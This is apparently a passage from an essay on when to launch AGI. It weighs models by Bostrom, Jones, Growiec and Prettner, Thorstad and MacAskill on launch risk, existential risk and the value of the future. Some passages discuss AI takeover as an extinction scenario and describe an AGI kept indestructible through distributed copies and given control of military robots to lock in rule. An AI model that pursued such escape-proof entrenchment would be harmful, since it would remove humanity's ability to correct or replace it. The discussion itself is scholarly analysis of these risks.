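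On what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, a person who reaches about 70 has had a full life, and further years add little. The young then have the most to lose from a failed launch and the old have little to gain from a successful one, so it becomes best to wait significantly longer before launching. Bostrom thinks people find this view attractive because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which AGI might cure. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people value the time they have left, but much weaker evidence about whether a life of 1,400 years is worth twenty lives of 70.

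### The deal that kills 97%

Critics of the paper have focused on another footnote, in which Bostrom says that the launch risk could also represent the share of humanity a launch is expected to kill. One launch might have a 97% chance of killing everyone and a 3% chance of giving everyone 1,400 years of life. Another might be certain to kill 97% of people, chosen at random, and give 1,400 years to the other 3%. Both offer each person 42 expected years, so both rank above a world without AGI in the go/no-go model.

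Most people would call the second launch an atrocity. Yet anyone who cares even slightly about future generations has reason to think the first is worse, because the second leaves about 250 million survivors who could have children and rebuild. The critics conclude that nobody should accept the gamble of the first launch unless they would also accept the second launch.

Bostrom replied that the go/no-go model was not meant to show that a 97% risk is acceptable. It shows only that life expectancy would rise, and his later models add some of what it leaves out. This reply addresses the objection to the 97% figure but leaves the objection to the method unanswered. Even the timing model supports launching at a 32% risk in one of the cases above, and the matching deal would kill 2.6 billion people.

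He also replied that killing people at random may be morally different from letting technology advance, even if the results are the same by every measure. Many people would agree. But this distinction constrains how anyone may pursue the objective, so accepting it means accepting that adding up life-years is not enough to settle the matter. It is also doubtful that a company is merely letting technology advance when it knowingly launches a system with a 32% chance of killing everyone.

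His last point was that a lottery gives people equal chances but very unequal outcomes, which some egalitarians oppose. This does favour the first launch, in which everyone shares the same fate, though that fate would most likely be death.

### What people want besides more years

Häggström objects that the model measures well-being but leaves out most of what people prefer, including his own concern for future generations. He thinks most people would find it absurd to be asked what risk of an AI apocalypse they would accept for a chance of living to 1,000. He calls it paternalistic for advocates of an early launch to answer that people are confused about their real interests. He also faults the paper for not addressing consent.

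The paper considers the love people have for others now alive. An old woman might accept a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, and a young man might want an earlier one for his parents' sake. Bostrom thinks these wishes roughly cancel out. He grants in a footnote that people may also care about generations that do not exist yet. In reply to similar criticism, he said that he sees the person-affecting view as only one part of a more complex morality, but worth studying separately. He added that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on the distant future.

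Spending less on future people is very different from being indifferent to whether any will exist, and even modest concern for them changes the result. In the example with a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year, the best time to launch in Bostrom's original model is after 9.4 years, at a risk of 19%. If people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy to make humanity more likely to survive, they could wait almost 20 years and launch at a risk of 6%. Häggström's claim about what most people would say is a guess, but his objection doesn't require them to be very altruistic.

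### Growth against extinction

In 2024 the economist Charles Jones published a model of a similar trade-off, in which AI speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. A planner chooses how long to keep the AI running. According to Bostrom's summary, the best length of time depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer.

For example, suppose that AI raises consumption by 10% a year and carries a 1% yearly risk of killing everyone, and that people today value a year of life at six times a year's consumption. Running the AI for another year is worthwhile as long as the 10% gain in consumption is worth more than the 1% risk of death, so the planner should stop when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption.

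How soon the planner stops running the AI depends on θ (theta), which measures how quickly the value of extra money falls as people get richer. Doubling a person's consumption halves the value of an extra dollar if θ is 1, and cuts it to a quarter if θ is 2. With θ at 1, the planner runs the AI for 40 years, until people are 55 times richer, and accepts a total extinction risk of 33%. With θ at 2, the planner stops after four and a half years and accepts a risk of about 4%. The planner stops because, as people get richer, more money adds less to their lives and the lives they could lose become more valuable.

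Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, model an AI takeover as a single gamble. "P(doom)" is the probability that AI destroys humanity. In their model, AI can bring explosive growth only if it takes over the main decisions in the economy. If its goals match human welfare, consumption can grow by 30% a year or more. If they do not, everyone dies at once. Without a takeover, there is no risk from AI, and consumption grows by 1.75% a year.

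The planner adds up the value of humanity's consumption over all future years, including that of people not yet born, although a discount rate of 3% gives little weight to anything more than a century away. The highest tolerable risk is the one at which the gamble has the same expected value as slow, safe growth. The middle column below gives the results for 30% growth and a 3% discount rate.

| θ | Highest tolerated risk of extinction | The same, if people now consume 50 times subsistence |
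|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Anything short of certainty | Anything short of certainty |
| 1 | 45% | 68% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 8.8% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 1.1% |

The jump between 1 and 1.5 occurs because utility has a ceiling only when θ is above 1. People already near that ceiling can gain very little, however rich they become. When θ is 1 or less, enough growth can make up for almost any risk. At 0.7 the value of future growth is infinite even after discounting, so the planner would take any gamble. Growiec and Prettner prefer values above 1, which most studies of individual behaviour support, and they conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety.

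The smallest figures are so low largely because people are assumed to be close to the ceiling already. The published results imply that today's consumption is set at about 47,000 times the level at which life has no value. Growiec and Prettner describe that level as bare subsistence, so a person who spends $47,000 a year would have to be able to survive on one dollar a year. The last column of the table repeats the calculation with people consuming 50 times subsistence. The tolerated risk rises about thirtyfold when θ is 1.5 and almost a thousandfold when θ is 2. A higher θ still means much less tolerance for risk, but the case for rejecting a risk as small as 0.28% is weaker than it looks.

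The same planner would accept certain extinction if it came late enough. A takeover that eventually kills everyone is worthwhile if the deaths come at least 196 years later with θ at 1.5, or at least 42 years later with θ at 1. Few people would accept either outcome, but at a discount rate of 3%, a year of human existence two centuries from now is worth about 0.25% as much as this year.

Bostrom accepts large risks, while a planner with ordinary caution accepts almost none. The main reason for the difference is that Bostrom's AGI gives people more years of life, while the planner's gives them more to consume each year. A rich person may gain little from more wealth but still want another century of health. Bostrom notes that when Jones lets AI reduce mortality as well, the tolerable risk becomes much greater. The case for taking a large risk therefore depends mostly on medicine, since greater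 wealth alone cannot support it.

Someone can accept a risk and still be willing to pay a lot to reduce it, which is the subject of a later paper by Jones. If a person has 40 years left and values each at six times a year's consumption, their remaining life is worth 240 years of consumption to them. Removing a one-percentage-point risk of death is then worth about 2.4 years of consumption, even if they are entirely selfish. Growiec and Prettner likewise find that planners with a low θ, who would accept a high risk of extinction, would still pay large sums to lower it. How much safety the money can buy remains uncertain.

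### When fear of extinction makes people impatient

Growiec and Prettner (2025) argue in *The Paradox of Doom* that a greater danger of extinction can weaken the will to prevent it, because people who think they may not live to see the future have less reason to invest in it. A selfish person discounts the future in the same way for their own yearly risk of death, *m*, and for humanity's yearly risk of extinction, *M*, since their chance of being alive next year is (1 − *m*)(1 − *M*). When *M* rises, they become more impatient and value long-term projects less, including projects that might prevent extinction.

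They allow one exception, for measures that people believe will lower the risk, and it covers much of what matters for AGI. The paradox applies to dangers that people face while they wait. In Bostrom's model, for example, a higher yearly risk of nuclear war is a reason to launch AGI sooner, because it raises the death rate before the launch. A higher risk from the launch itself is a reason to launch later, because people can avoid it by waiting. Someone who learns that the world is more dangerous than they thought therefore needs to know where the danger comes from before deciding whether to hurry.

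The calculation also changes for people who care about their descendants as much as themselves. Growiec and Prettner show that if births replace deaths, individual mortality drops out of a family's discount rate and only the risk of extinction remains. The deaths of people now alive then no longer give such a family a reason to hurry AGI development.

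## Reducing existential risk

The objective of reducing existential risk is the extreme form of this concern for descendants. It ranks options only by the probability that humanity avoids an existential catastrophe. By this standard, AGI launches in 2030 and 2090 are equally good if they leave humanity with the same chance, even though few people alive today would live to see the later one.

### What a delay costs

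The usual argument for such a narrow aim is that the future could be enormous. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates how many lives it could contain. Bostrom counts about 10¹³ stars in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. He estimates that each star could power computers performing 10⁴² operations a second, using technology that engineers have so far only outlined, and that simulating a human brain takes about 10¹⁷ operations a second. A civilisation that had settled the supercluster could therefore run about 10³⁸ simulated human lives per century, so each second of delay in settling it loses about 10²⁹ potential lives. If only biological people count, and each star supports ten billion of them, the loss is still more than ten trillion lives a second.

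Bostrom concludes from these numbers that reducing existential risk matters more than speed, although they seem to favor extreme haste. Galaxies last for billions of years. If a settled future would last one billion years, a year's delay loses a billionth of it, while an extra percentage point of existential risk loses a hundredth of it in expectation. Cutting the risk by one percentage point is therefore worth a delay of 10 million years.

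By the same arithmetic, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it cuts existential risk by at least one ten-millionth of a percentage point. For someone who minimises deaths, the break-even was 0.75 percentage points, over seven million times higher.

Bostrom thinks the argument works for many people who are not utilitarians. They can value friendship, achievement or beauty as well as happiness, as long as they do not value a good life less because many others exist or because it comes later. Moderate exceptions to either condition make no difference.

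A person-affecting view changes the result. In 2003, Bostrom estimated that sudden extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of six billion people, a disaster on roughly the scale of world poverty or disease. If some of those people might live long enough to benefit from space settlement, they would lose far more, but they would also need the technology to arrive before they died. Bostrom analyzes this trade-off in detail in his 2026 paper.

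### Maxipok and the four kinds of catastrophe

Bostrom's 2013 paper *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* divides existential catastrophes into four kinds. Each is defined in relation to technological maturity, the point at which a civilisation has nearly as much economic productivity and control over nature as is physically feasible.

- **Human extinction:** humanity dies out before it reaches technological maturity.
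- **Permanent stagnation:** humanity survives but never reaches maturity, for example because civilisation collapses and never recovers.
- **Flawed realisation:** humanity reaches maturity in a form that is dismal and impossible to repair, such as a permanent tyranny.
- **Subsequent ruination:** humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and later loses them for ever.

The launch risk is higher when the objective is to reduce existential risk than when it is only to prevent extinction. If a launch has a 5% chance of killing everyone and a separate 10% chance of installing a permanent tyranny, its launch risk is 15%, even if the tyranny kills nobody. A permanent ban on AGI could also count as a catastrophe if humanity cannot reach maturity without AGI. Bostrom's definition refers to "Earth-originating intelligent life", so it leaves open whether a civilisation of AI systems would count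 as survival.

Maxipok, short for maximising the probability of an "OK outcome", is meant for people who are trying to do good impartially. Bostrom does not present it as an absolute principle, since people have other moral aims. He contrasts it with maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Because no option can rule out extinction, people following maximin would enjoy themselves while they can, whereas those following maxipok would try to make extinction less likely. But maxipok treats a barely acceptable future and a superb one as equally good, and *Beyond Existential Risk*, a 2026 paper from the research organisation Forethought, argues against the principle.

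To show how much is at stake, Bostrom also considered a future without space travel or digital minds. One billion people live on Earth at any time for the next billion years, each for a century, which makes 10¹⁶ lives. Reducing existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, would then be worth

10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives,

as much as saving 100 million people.

### The launch date with the best chance of survival

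Waiting makes AGI safer but leaves humanity exposed to other dangers. Let *b* be the background existential hazard, and assume that a successful launch ends it, for example because a superintelligence can prevent engineered pandemics and nuclear wars. As before, the launch risk starts at *p*₀ and safety work reduces it at rate *r*. The chance that humanity survives both a wait of *t* years and the launch is

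S(*t*) = e^(−*bt*) × (1 − *p*₀e^(−*rt*)).

To find the best date, compare what humanity gains and loses by waiting slightly longer. Call the launch risk at that moment *p*. Waiting lowers it at a rate of *rp* per year. The cost is the background hazard *b*, but that matters only in the cases where the launch would have succeeded, so the cost is *b*(1 − *p*) per year. While *p* is high, the gain is larger. The chance of survival peaks when the two are equal:

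*rp* = *b*(1 − *p*), so *p* = *b* / (*b* + *r*).

If today's risk is above that level, the best wait is (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*b* + *r*) / *b*] years. If it is lower, humanity should launch now. This is the same rule that maximised life expectancy in Bostrom's model, except that the background existential hazard replaces background mortality and a successful launch reduces that hazard to zero.

Estimates of the background hazard vary widely. The Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change, assumed a 0.1% chance of extinction per year. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks this figure is at least ten times too high, according to *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The table lists the best number of years to wait before launch if the launch risk starts at 50%.

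| Background hazard per year | Risk falls 1% a year | 5% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 391 | 108 | 59 | 11.8 | 4.1 |
| 0.1% | 170 | 64 | 38 | 8.4 | 3.1 |
| 1% | 0.3 | 22 | 17 | 5.1 | 2.1 |

With an annual hazard of 0.1% and a launch risk that falls by 10% a year, humanity's chance of survival is highest if it launches after 38 years, when the launch risk is 0.9%. Its overall chance is then 95%, compared with 81% if it launches after 9.4 years, the best date for life expectancy in Bostrom's original model. The calculation does not include the roughly 1.8 billion deaths that would occur during the extra 28 years at the present death rate.

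The waits in the bottom row are mostly close to the best ones for today's population under a realistic death rate. A hazard of 1% a year is slightly higher than the share of people who die each year, so both objectives penalise delay about equally. But few people think the world is that dangerous. At 1% a year, the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century would be 63%, even without AGI.

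Damon Binder published a model with the same structure in 2021. His rule is to delay the launch as long as another year of waiting raises the chance of success by a larger percentage than the annual background hazard. If the hazard is 0.1% a year and the launch risk falls by 10% a year, his formula gives an acceptable launch risk of about 1%, consistent with the table. He was surprised how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

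Binder also considers people who care more about their own survival, or their country's, than about humanity's. A government that sees a 1% chance each year of losing everything in a nuclear war would launch AGI at a risk of almost 9%. He worries that publishing a new safety technique could therefore do harm by making AGI safe enough for such a government but not for humanity, for example by cutting the launch risk from 12% to 8%. This would do harm only if something would otherwise have stopped that government from launching. If the risk was falling by 10% a year anyway, the government would have launched three years later at nearly 9%, so the technique would have made humanity slightly safer.

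### Why not wait for ever

Even an objective that ignores delay favours launching AGI eventually if humanity faces a constant background hazard. Over a long enough time, that hazard makes a catastrophe practically certain, so even a dangerous launch offers better odds than waiting forever. For example, if launching today carries a 50% risk and the hazard is 0.1% a year, humanity has a 50% chance of surviving either a launch today or a 693-year wait. Waiting any longer would be worse than launching today, however safe AGI had become by then.

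The best time to launch can come much sooner if safety research stalls. If the risk falls from 50% to 10% over 15 years and then stops falling, waiting longer adds danger and no benefit, so launching at a 10% risk is best under this objective.

This argument depends on AGI removing other dangers. If a successful launch only reduces the hazard from *b* to *b*₁, and launch dates are judged by humanity's expected survival time, the acceptable launch risk is (*b* − *b*₁) / (*b* + *r*). If AGI halves the hazard, the acceptable risk is half what it would be if AGI eliminated the hazard. If AGI leaves other dangers unchanged, no launch risk is acceptable, and humanity should never launch for the sake of survival alone. There would also be much less reason to risk a launch if treaties and vaccines could bring the background hazard close to zero without AGI.

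### Whether people who may never exist count

Bostrom's numbers do not matter to someone who thinks that possible people do not count. The philosopher Jan Narveson held that we should make people happy, but that creating happy people is morally neutral. Most objections to Bostrom's argument only reduce the value of the future, which can still be enormous if the future is big enough. But if creating a happy life has no value, creating 10¹⁶ of them has none either, so neutrality may hold up even against astronomical numbers, as the philosopher David Thorstad (2023) notes in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*.

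Neutrality, the view that adding a person makes the world neither better nor worse, has trouble with comparisons between possible lives. In one version of the philosopher John Broome's argument, a couple might have no child, a child with a fairly good life, or a child with an excellent life. If neutrality is true, the world with the fairly good life is exactly as good as the childless one, and so is the world with the excellent life. Those two worlds must then be equally good, but the excellent life is clearly better. A defender of neutrality can avoid the contradiction by saying that worlds with different people can't be ranked, even as equally good. That makes it hard to say anything about policies that change who will exist, as nearly all decisions about AGI do.

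Neutrality also seems lopsided, because almost everyone thinks it is wrong to create a child who will only suffer. If future misery is a reason against creating someone, future happiness looks like a reason in favour. The philosopher Johann Frick answers by comparing having children to making promises. People have a reason to keep the promises they make, but no reason to make promises just so that they can keep them. Similarly, he argues, parents must make sure that any child they have will live well, but the chance of a good life gives them no reason to have a child.

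Frick's answer makes neutrality a reasonable position, but people who give possible lives even a little weight cannot use it. With 10¹⁶ lives ahead, weighting each at a millionth of a present life is enough for future people to matter more in total than everyone now alive.

### Whether survival now leads to a long future

In his main objection, Thorstad accepts that future people count in full. He argues in *High risk, low reward* (2023) that people who think the world is very dangerous, whom he calls pessimists, should value preventing a single catastrophe less, because another will probably follow. His example is a risk of 20% per century. Toby Ord, who wrote *The Precipice*, puts the risk of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six.

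If existential risk is the same in every century, eliminating it for the present century adds exactly one century to humanity's expected future, however high or low the risk is. With a risk of 20% per century, humanity can expect to complete four more centuries on average, and making the present century perfectly safe raises this to five. With a risk of 1%, the average rises from 99 to 100.

For a pessimist who puts existential risk at 20% per century, the more ambitious project of cutting that risk to 18% in every future century would add only slightly more than half the value of the present century. Even if the value of each century grows as the square of time, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth only 4.5 times the value of the present century.

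The same point undermines the claim about a millionth of a percentage point. To have even a 10⁻⁸ chance of lasting a billion years, humanity would need to keep its risk per century below about two in a million, which is about 100,000 times lower than the pessimist's figure. Making the present century a little safer would not achieve that. If the risk in every later century stays at 20%, and a billion people live in each, cutting this century's risk by 10⁻⁸ is worth about 50 lives instead of 100 million.

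Survival now is worth far more if humanity is passing through a "time of perils", a dangerous period that ends in lasting safety. The table shows Thorstad's figures for the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, measured in centuries of human life. The figures are based on a 20% risk per century until the dangerous period ends.

| Risk per century afterwards | Dangerous period lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
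|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

Thorstad compares humanity facing existential risk to a person with a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts for one weekend, they should do almost anything to survive it. If it lasts a year, they will almost certainly die anyway and might as well enjoy the time they have.

Thorstad doubts that the danger will end quickly. Some writers hope that humanity will become wiser, but he finds little detail on how this would cut the risk by a factor of thousands. The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that richer societies will spend more on safety, because extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose. Thorstad replies that new technology causes most of the danger and that safety technology can add to it. For example, a system that can deflect asteroids away from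 Earth could also steer one towards it.

But Thorstad sets aside the possibility most relevant to AGI, that AI could end the time of perils by putting civilisation under a single agent able to manage existential risks. He mentions it in a footnote but considers it too large a subject for the paper. *Extinction risk and longtermism* treats it as one of the main replies to him. Launching AGI may also be a risk that humanity faces only once, whereas a nuclear arsenal is dangerous every year it exists. The post gives a 5% or 10% chance that something, whether AI, space settlement or an unforeseen development, will secure humanity's long-term survival, but describes this as a subjective judgement.

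The post also argues that uncertainty about the annual extinction risk makes a long future more likely than a single best guess implies. If the Stern Review's 0.1% and Ng's 0.01% are equally credible, humanity has an 18% chance of surviving 10,000 years, whereas the average of the two rates, 0.055%, would give only a 0.4% chance. This reply is weaker than it looks against Thorstad's basic model, because making one century safe adds only one century to the expected future under either rate. It does help the case for reducing a danger that humanity faces only once, since getting past that danger secures the whole expected future.

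The survival case for launching AGI and the prospect of a long future both depend on whether a successful launch would end other existential risks. If it would, there is a strong reason to launch eventually and an even stronger reason to get the launch right. If the risk stays at 20% per century whatever happens, AGI does not improve humanity's chances of survival. Humanity would last about another 450 years on average, and delaying AGI's other benefits by a year would forfeit them for roughly 0.2% of that time. To be worthwhile, the delay would have to cut the launch risk by about 0.2 percentage points, which is much closer to the death-minimiser's 0.75 than to Bostrom's ten-millionth of a point. For someone who expects this constant risk, the timing of benefits is no longer negligible, and Maxipok is a poor guide.

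### How many people the future will hold

Even a long future might contain fewer people than Bostrom assumed. Thorstad cites a projection in which women eventually average 1.66 children each, so the population keeps shrinking and only 20 to 30 billion more people are ever born. If the loss of each of 30 billion future lives is as bad as a death, extinction today is equivalent to about 38 billion deaths, including those of the 8 billion people now alive. The break-even for a year's delay then falls from 0.75 percentage points to 0.16, while Bostrom's numbers imply a much larger drop.

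Space settlement could reverse this decline, but the result depends heavily on its speed. The philosopher Christian Tarsney compared spending a million dollars on global health with spending it to make extinction in the next thousand years less likely. He assumed that humanity would afterwards spread through space at a tenth of the speed of light, and found that reducing the risk of extinction does more good if the continuing risk after that period is below about 1.3% per century. When Thorstad recalculated this assuming that each colony needs a thousand years to grow before it sends out settlers, the threshold fell to about 0.15%.

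Thorstad's population estimates leave out digital minds, which he says may follow very different dynamics. This is a large omission for AGI, since simulated people make up nearly all of Bostrom's 10³⁸ lives per century. But this dependence on simulated people also means that the largest estimates are relevant only to those who think that such minds are possible and that their lives matter.

### Multiplying by tiny probabilities

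Maximizing expected value leads to strange recommendations when the stakes are very large. If 10¹⁶ lives are at stake, a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing extinction saves 10 million lives in expectation, so it ranks above saving a million people for certain. Philosophers call a theory fanatical if it implies that a large enough benefit is worth choosing over a smaller, certain one, however unlikely the larger benefit is.

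One remedy is to ignore probabilities below some threshold. *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)* (Thorstad, 2025) lists several proposed thresholds. The Marquis de Condorcet suggested about one in 100,000, the mathematician Émile Borel one in a million, and the philosopher Bradley Monton one in two quadrillion.

Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, philosophers who defend giving priority to the far future, argue that the case for reducing existential risk does not depend on chances too small to act on. They think a well-spent billion dollars would have at least a one-in-100,000 chance of preventing an AI catastrophe, and people already wear cycle helmets on journeys with a one-in-a-million risk of death.

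Applying a threshold also leads to different advice depending on how finely one divides a decision. If a million people each reduce the risk by one part in a billion, together they reduce it by 0.1 percentage points, yet under Borel's threshold none of them has a reason to act.

Governments and companies deciding when to launch AGI face even larger probabilities. If a year of safety work cuts the launch risk from 10% to 9%, that reduction matters regardless of how one treats tiny probabilities. However, the chance that survival leads to an astronomically large future may be small. The philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell argues that a 1% chance of such a future is enough to make reducing existential risk important, even if the other 99% of the probability is assigned to models in which little is at stake.

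Thorstad replies that even a 1% probability needs an argument. He imagines a "time of carols" in which everyone is forced to listen to Christmas carols forever. The stakes would be huge, but he would put the probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. The time of perils is more plausible, but the versions behind the largest estimates combine several strong claims: that the risk is very high now, that it will fall by a factor of 10,000 or more within a few centuries, and that it will then stay low for perhaps a billion years. Each further doubt, about population or ethics, lowers the estimate by more orders of magnitude.

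Yetter-Chappell replied in a comment under Thorstad's post that he had used the 1% only to illustrate how expected value works. Thorstad's earlier paper had called the case for a time of perils inconclusive, but that is no reason to treat its probability as negligible. Thorstad has granted in a forum discussion that even a one-in-a-million chance that a strong version of the time of perils hypothesis is true would, on many assumptions, give existential risk reduction astronomical value.

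Yetter-Chappell's logic is right, but there is still disagreement about how likely a billion-year future is. Assuming no space settlement or digital minds, a 1% chance of such a future makes delaying AGI by a year worthwhile if the delay cuts existential risk by 0.00001 percentage points. If the chance is one in a million, the delay would have to cut the risk by about 0.1 percentage points.

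## Maximising the value of the future

Yetter-Chappell and Thorstad disagree about how long the future might last. How good it would be matters just as much to someone who wants to maximise its value. Unlike Maxipok, this objective also ranks the futures that avoid an existential catastrophe against each other. Someone with this objective would choose a 90% chance of an excellent future over a 95% chance of one four-fifths as good, because 0.9 is more than 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76.

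### Survival and quality

*Beyond Existential Risk*, a Forethought paper by William MacAskill and Guive Assadi, argues against Maxipok. They ask why only drastic losses should count, when smaller ones could also last for ever. In *Against Maxipok*, a summary of the paper, they say that people can substantially improve the long-term future by means other than reducing existential risk.

They split the effect of any action into two parts. Let P be the probability that humanity avoids an existential catastrophe, and K the expected value of the future if it does. The letter b marks the baseline, in which the decision-maker wastes their time or money, and x marks the action under consideration. If a catastrophe has a value of zero, the action changes the expected value of the future by

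Px·Kx − Pb·Kb = (Px − Pb)·Kb + Px·(Kx − Kb).

The action's existential impact, (Px − Pb)·Kb, comes from changing the chance of survival. Its trajectory impact, Px·(Kx − Kb), comes from changing how good the future is, given survival.

The paper's main example is a world in which small terrorist groups can build biological weapons that would kill everyone. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to 0%. It would also lock in more authoritarian rule and reduce cultural and moral diversity, which would make the future 5% worse at all later times. If the future without a world government has a value of 1, the existential impact is 0.01 × 1 = +0.01 and the trajectory impact is 1 × (0.95 − 1) = −0.05. Expected value falls from 0.99 to 0.95. Under Maxipok, the world government is still the better choice, because a 5% loss is not drastic enough to count as a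 catastrophe. By expected value, the world government would be worthwhile only if it removed an extinction risk above 5%.

The same arithmetic applies to slowing down AGI. Suppose that existential risk is 10% and a pause would cut it to 8%. If governments could enforce the pause only through permanent worldwide surveillance that made the future 3% worse, expected value would fall from 0.90 to 0.92 × 0.97 ≈ 0.89. A pause that reduced risk by the same amount without permanent surveillance would raise expected value to 0.92.

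A commenter on *Against Maxipok* on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that Maxipok is a rule of thumb and should be judged by how often it gives good advice compared with other rules. MacAskill and Assadi argue against a stricter claim, that whenever the long-term stakes are highest, any action that is near-best overall must also be close to near-best at reducing existential risk. The commenter is right that one counterexample does not refute a rule of thumb, but the world-government case does show that the rule is likely to fail when people make permanent political sacrifices for safety.

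### Whether the future is all or nothing

Following Maxipok would rarely be a mistake if almost every possible future were either very good or nearly worthless. Improving an already very good future would add little, so only the odds of getting one would matter. MacAskill and Assadi call the claim that futures divide this way Dichotomy, and consider three defences of it.

Bostrom suggested that sufficiently good civilisations would gradually approach the best possible path. A society good enough to achieve 1% of what is possible might go on to achieve 90%. MacAskill and Assadi reply that an immortal dictator who controlled the world might learn what is morally best and not care, or might refuse to hear the arguments for fear of being persuaded.

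Extreme wealth could also push people towards doing good. They eventually run out of worthwhile ways to spend money on themselves, so in a very rich civilisation, people with even a weak wish to do good could devote most of their resources to it. But some selfish wishes have no limit. If many people each want to be the richest person alive, no amount of wealth will satisfy them all. Others may spend their fortunes on mistaken ideals, such as building endless temples to a god.

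A reader of *Against Maxipok* thought that people who want to do whatever is right, rather than promote a particular cause, would come to agree as they shared evidence, so their futures would resemble each other. This agreement would make those futures good only if the shared view was correct, and it would not affect people who were not trying to do right.

A second defence is that value has an upper limit. Imagine a hundred billion people who are free and wonderfully happy, with no war and very little suffering, even among animals. Few people would swap this world for a 0.1% chance of something better and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction. Their refusal suggests that this world already has a large part of the value of the best possible future, although strictly it implies only that the best future is less than 1,000 times as good.

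A ceiling on goodness supports Dichotomy only if badness also has a limit. MacAskill and Assadi imagine a solar system whose resources all support beings in excruciating pain. Making this hell ten times bigger seems to make it about ten times worse, so badness may have no limit. Humanity could in principle reach about 10²² star systems. Suppose one happy solar system comes close to the ceiling, while badness grows with every star system added to the hell. Then even a one-in-10²² chance that all of them become hells is enough to cancel the value of survival, and someone who believed this might want to hasten extinction.

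Another comment under the post questioned whether such futures are likely, because beings who can end their lives would not go on living in agony. The exception would be someone who creates suffering to threaten others. This argument is less reassuring about farm animals, which cannot choose to end their lives, and about digital minds, which people could design without that choice.

The third defence is that the best use of resources is so much better than nearly all others that any future without it is almost worthless by comparison. MacAskill and Assadi call this hypothetical best use "valorium". They say the defence works only if other positive uses produce, on average, less than a thousandth as much value as the best.

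MacAskill and Assadi find the evidence mixed on whether the best possible experiences are far better than ordinary ones, and they remain agnostic. In one survey, over half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense, which suggests that they may be. On the other hand, sensations of light, sound and weight grow roughly with the logarithm of the stimulus, and pleasure may do the same. Most people would probably also prefer ten years as good as the best moments of their lives to a 0.1% chance of ten years of the best possible experience and otherwise ten neutral years. The gamble has the higher expected value only if the best possible experience is more than a thousand times as good as those moments, and the survey's ratio of two is far below that.

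Even if valorium exists, some groups might produce it while others do not. The value of the future could then be anywhere between nothing and the maximum, depending on how much of space each group controls. Raising the share controlled by a group with good values from 50% to 51% would improve the future, but not drastically. This argument against Dichotomy is stronger than the replies to the separate defences, because it holds even if valorium is real or some societies do drift towards the best path.

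One commenter thought dividing up space could instead support Dichotomy. If a vast number of groups each developed independently, their differences would average out, and most surviving futures would be about equally good. Avoiding extinction before space settlement would then matter most. But the average could change if something affected all the groups at once, such as the values developers build into AI systems that every group relies on.

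Uncertainty also counts against Dichotomy. Someone who thinks it is 50% likely to be true should still expect many futures to fall in the middle, unless the stakes are far higher if it is true. MacAskill and Assadi reject that exception because it would give increasing weight to more extreme views, even as they became less likely.

The weaker claim that maxipok is a good guide to most decisions about AGI is easier to defend against these arguments. It would hold if, as one reader says, most kinds of lock-in that rule out the best outcomes also leave the future less than 10% as good as it would otherwise be, and so already count as existential catastrophes. But many peaceful and prosperous futures might then count as catastrophes too, and people who want to prevent them would need to know which institutions and values to lock in or keep out.

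### Whether lock-in can last

All of this assumes that people today can change the distant future. Extinction is permanent, but the effects of other present choices may fade, since empires fall and constitutions change within centuries. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) argues that extinction is less exceptional than it seems and that AGI could make other changes just as lasting.

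If humans died out but most other mammals survived, MacAskill thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilisation. Even if none did, he sees about a 50% chance that aliens would settle our part of space. Together, these guesses imply only about a 25% chance that this region would stay empty. Preventing extinction would then mostly change who lives here, and it would be valuable partly because human civilisation might be better than its replacement. An AI takeover would probably leave a civilisation of AI systems, so calling it a long-term disaster also requires a judgement about which civilisation is better. If people can make that judgement, they may also be able to judge between different human-led futures.

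MacAskill borrows a definition of lock-in from Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. Under this definition, an event locks in a feature of the world if the feature's long-run outcome is truly uncertain before the event and much less uncertain afterwards. The feature can still change. For example, if the event settles which country dominates the world, that country's government could still change many times.

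AGI could make it possible to enforce a constitution indefinitely. A dominant government would first train an AGI to understand the constitution and to aim to enforce it. It would then give that AGI control over police and military robots, and store copies of it in many places so that nobody could destroy them all. Finally, it would use the original copies to check that later versions still had the same goals. MacAskill compares this to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what the US Constitution means, instead of having the Supreme Court interpret it. Two rival countries could enforce a treaty in much the same way if each could verify what the other's AI systems were built to do.

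AGI could also lead to technologies that stop old rulers and old ideas from dying out. A dictator might live for millions of years or fill the government with copies of himself, and parents or governments might choose the values of the next generation. The distances between star systems may make them so easy to defend that whoever settles them first keeps them.

A reader of *Against Maxipok* pointed out that an AGI with fixed goals would keep learning about the world. New evidence could change how it pursued those goals, and new experience could slowly change what the concepts in them meant. Consulting the original copies would help against gradual drift, but those copies would also have to interpret old rules in situations nobody imagined when the constitution was written. Today's rules are therefore unlikely to last unchanged for millions of years. Present choices would still matter if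 they made some long-run outcomes more likely than others.

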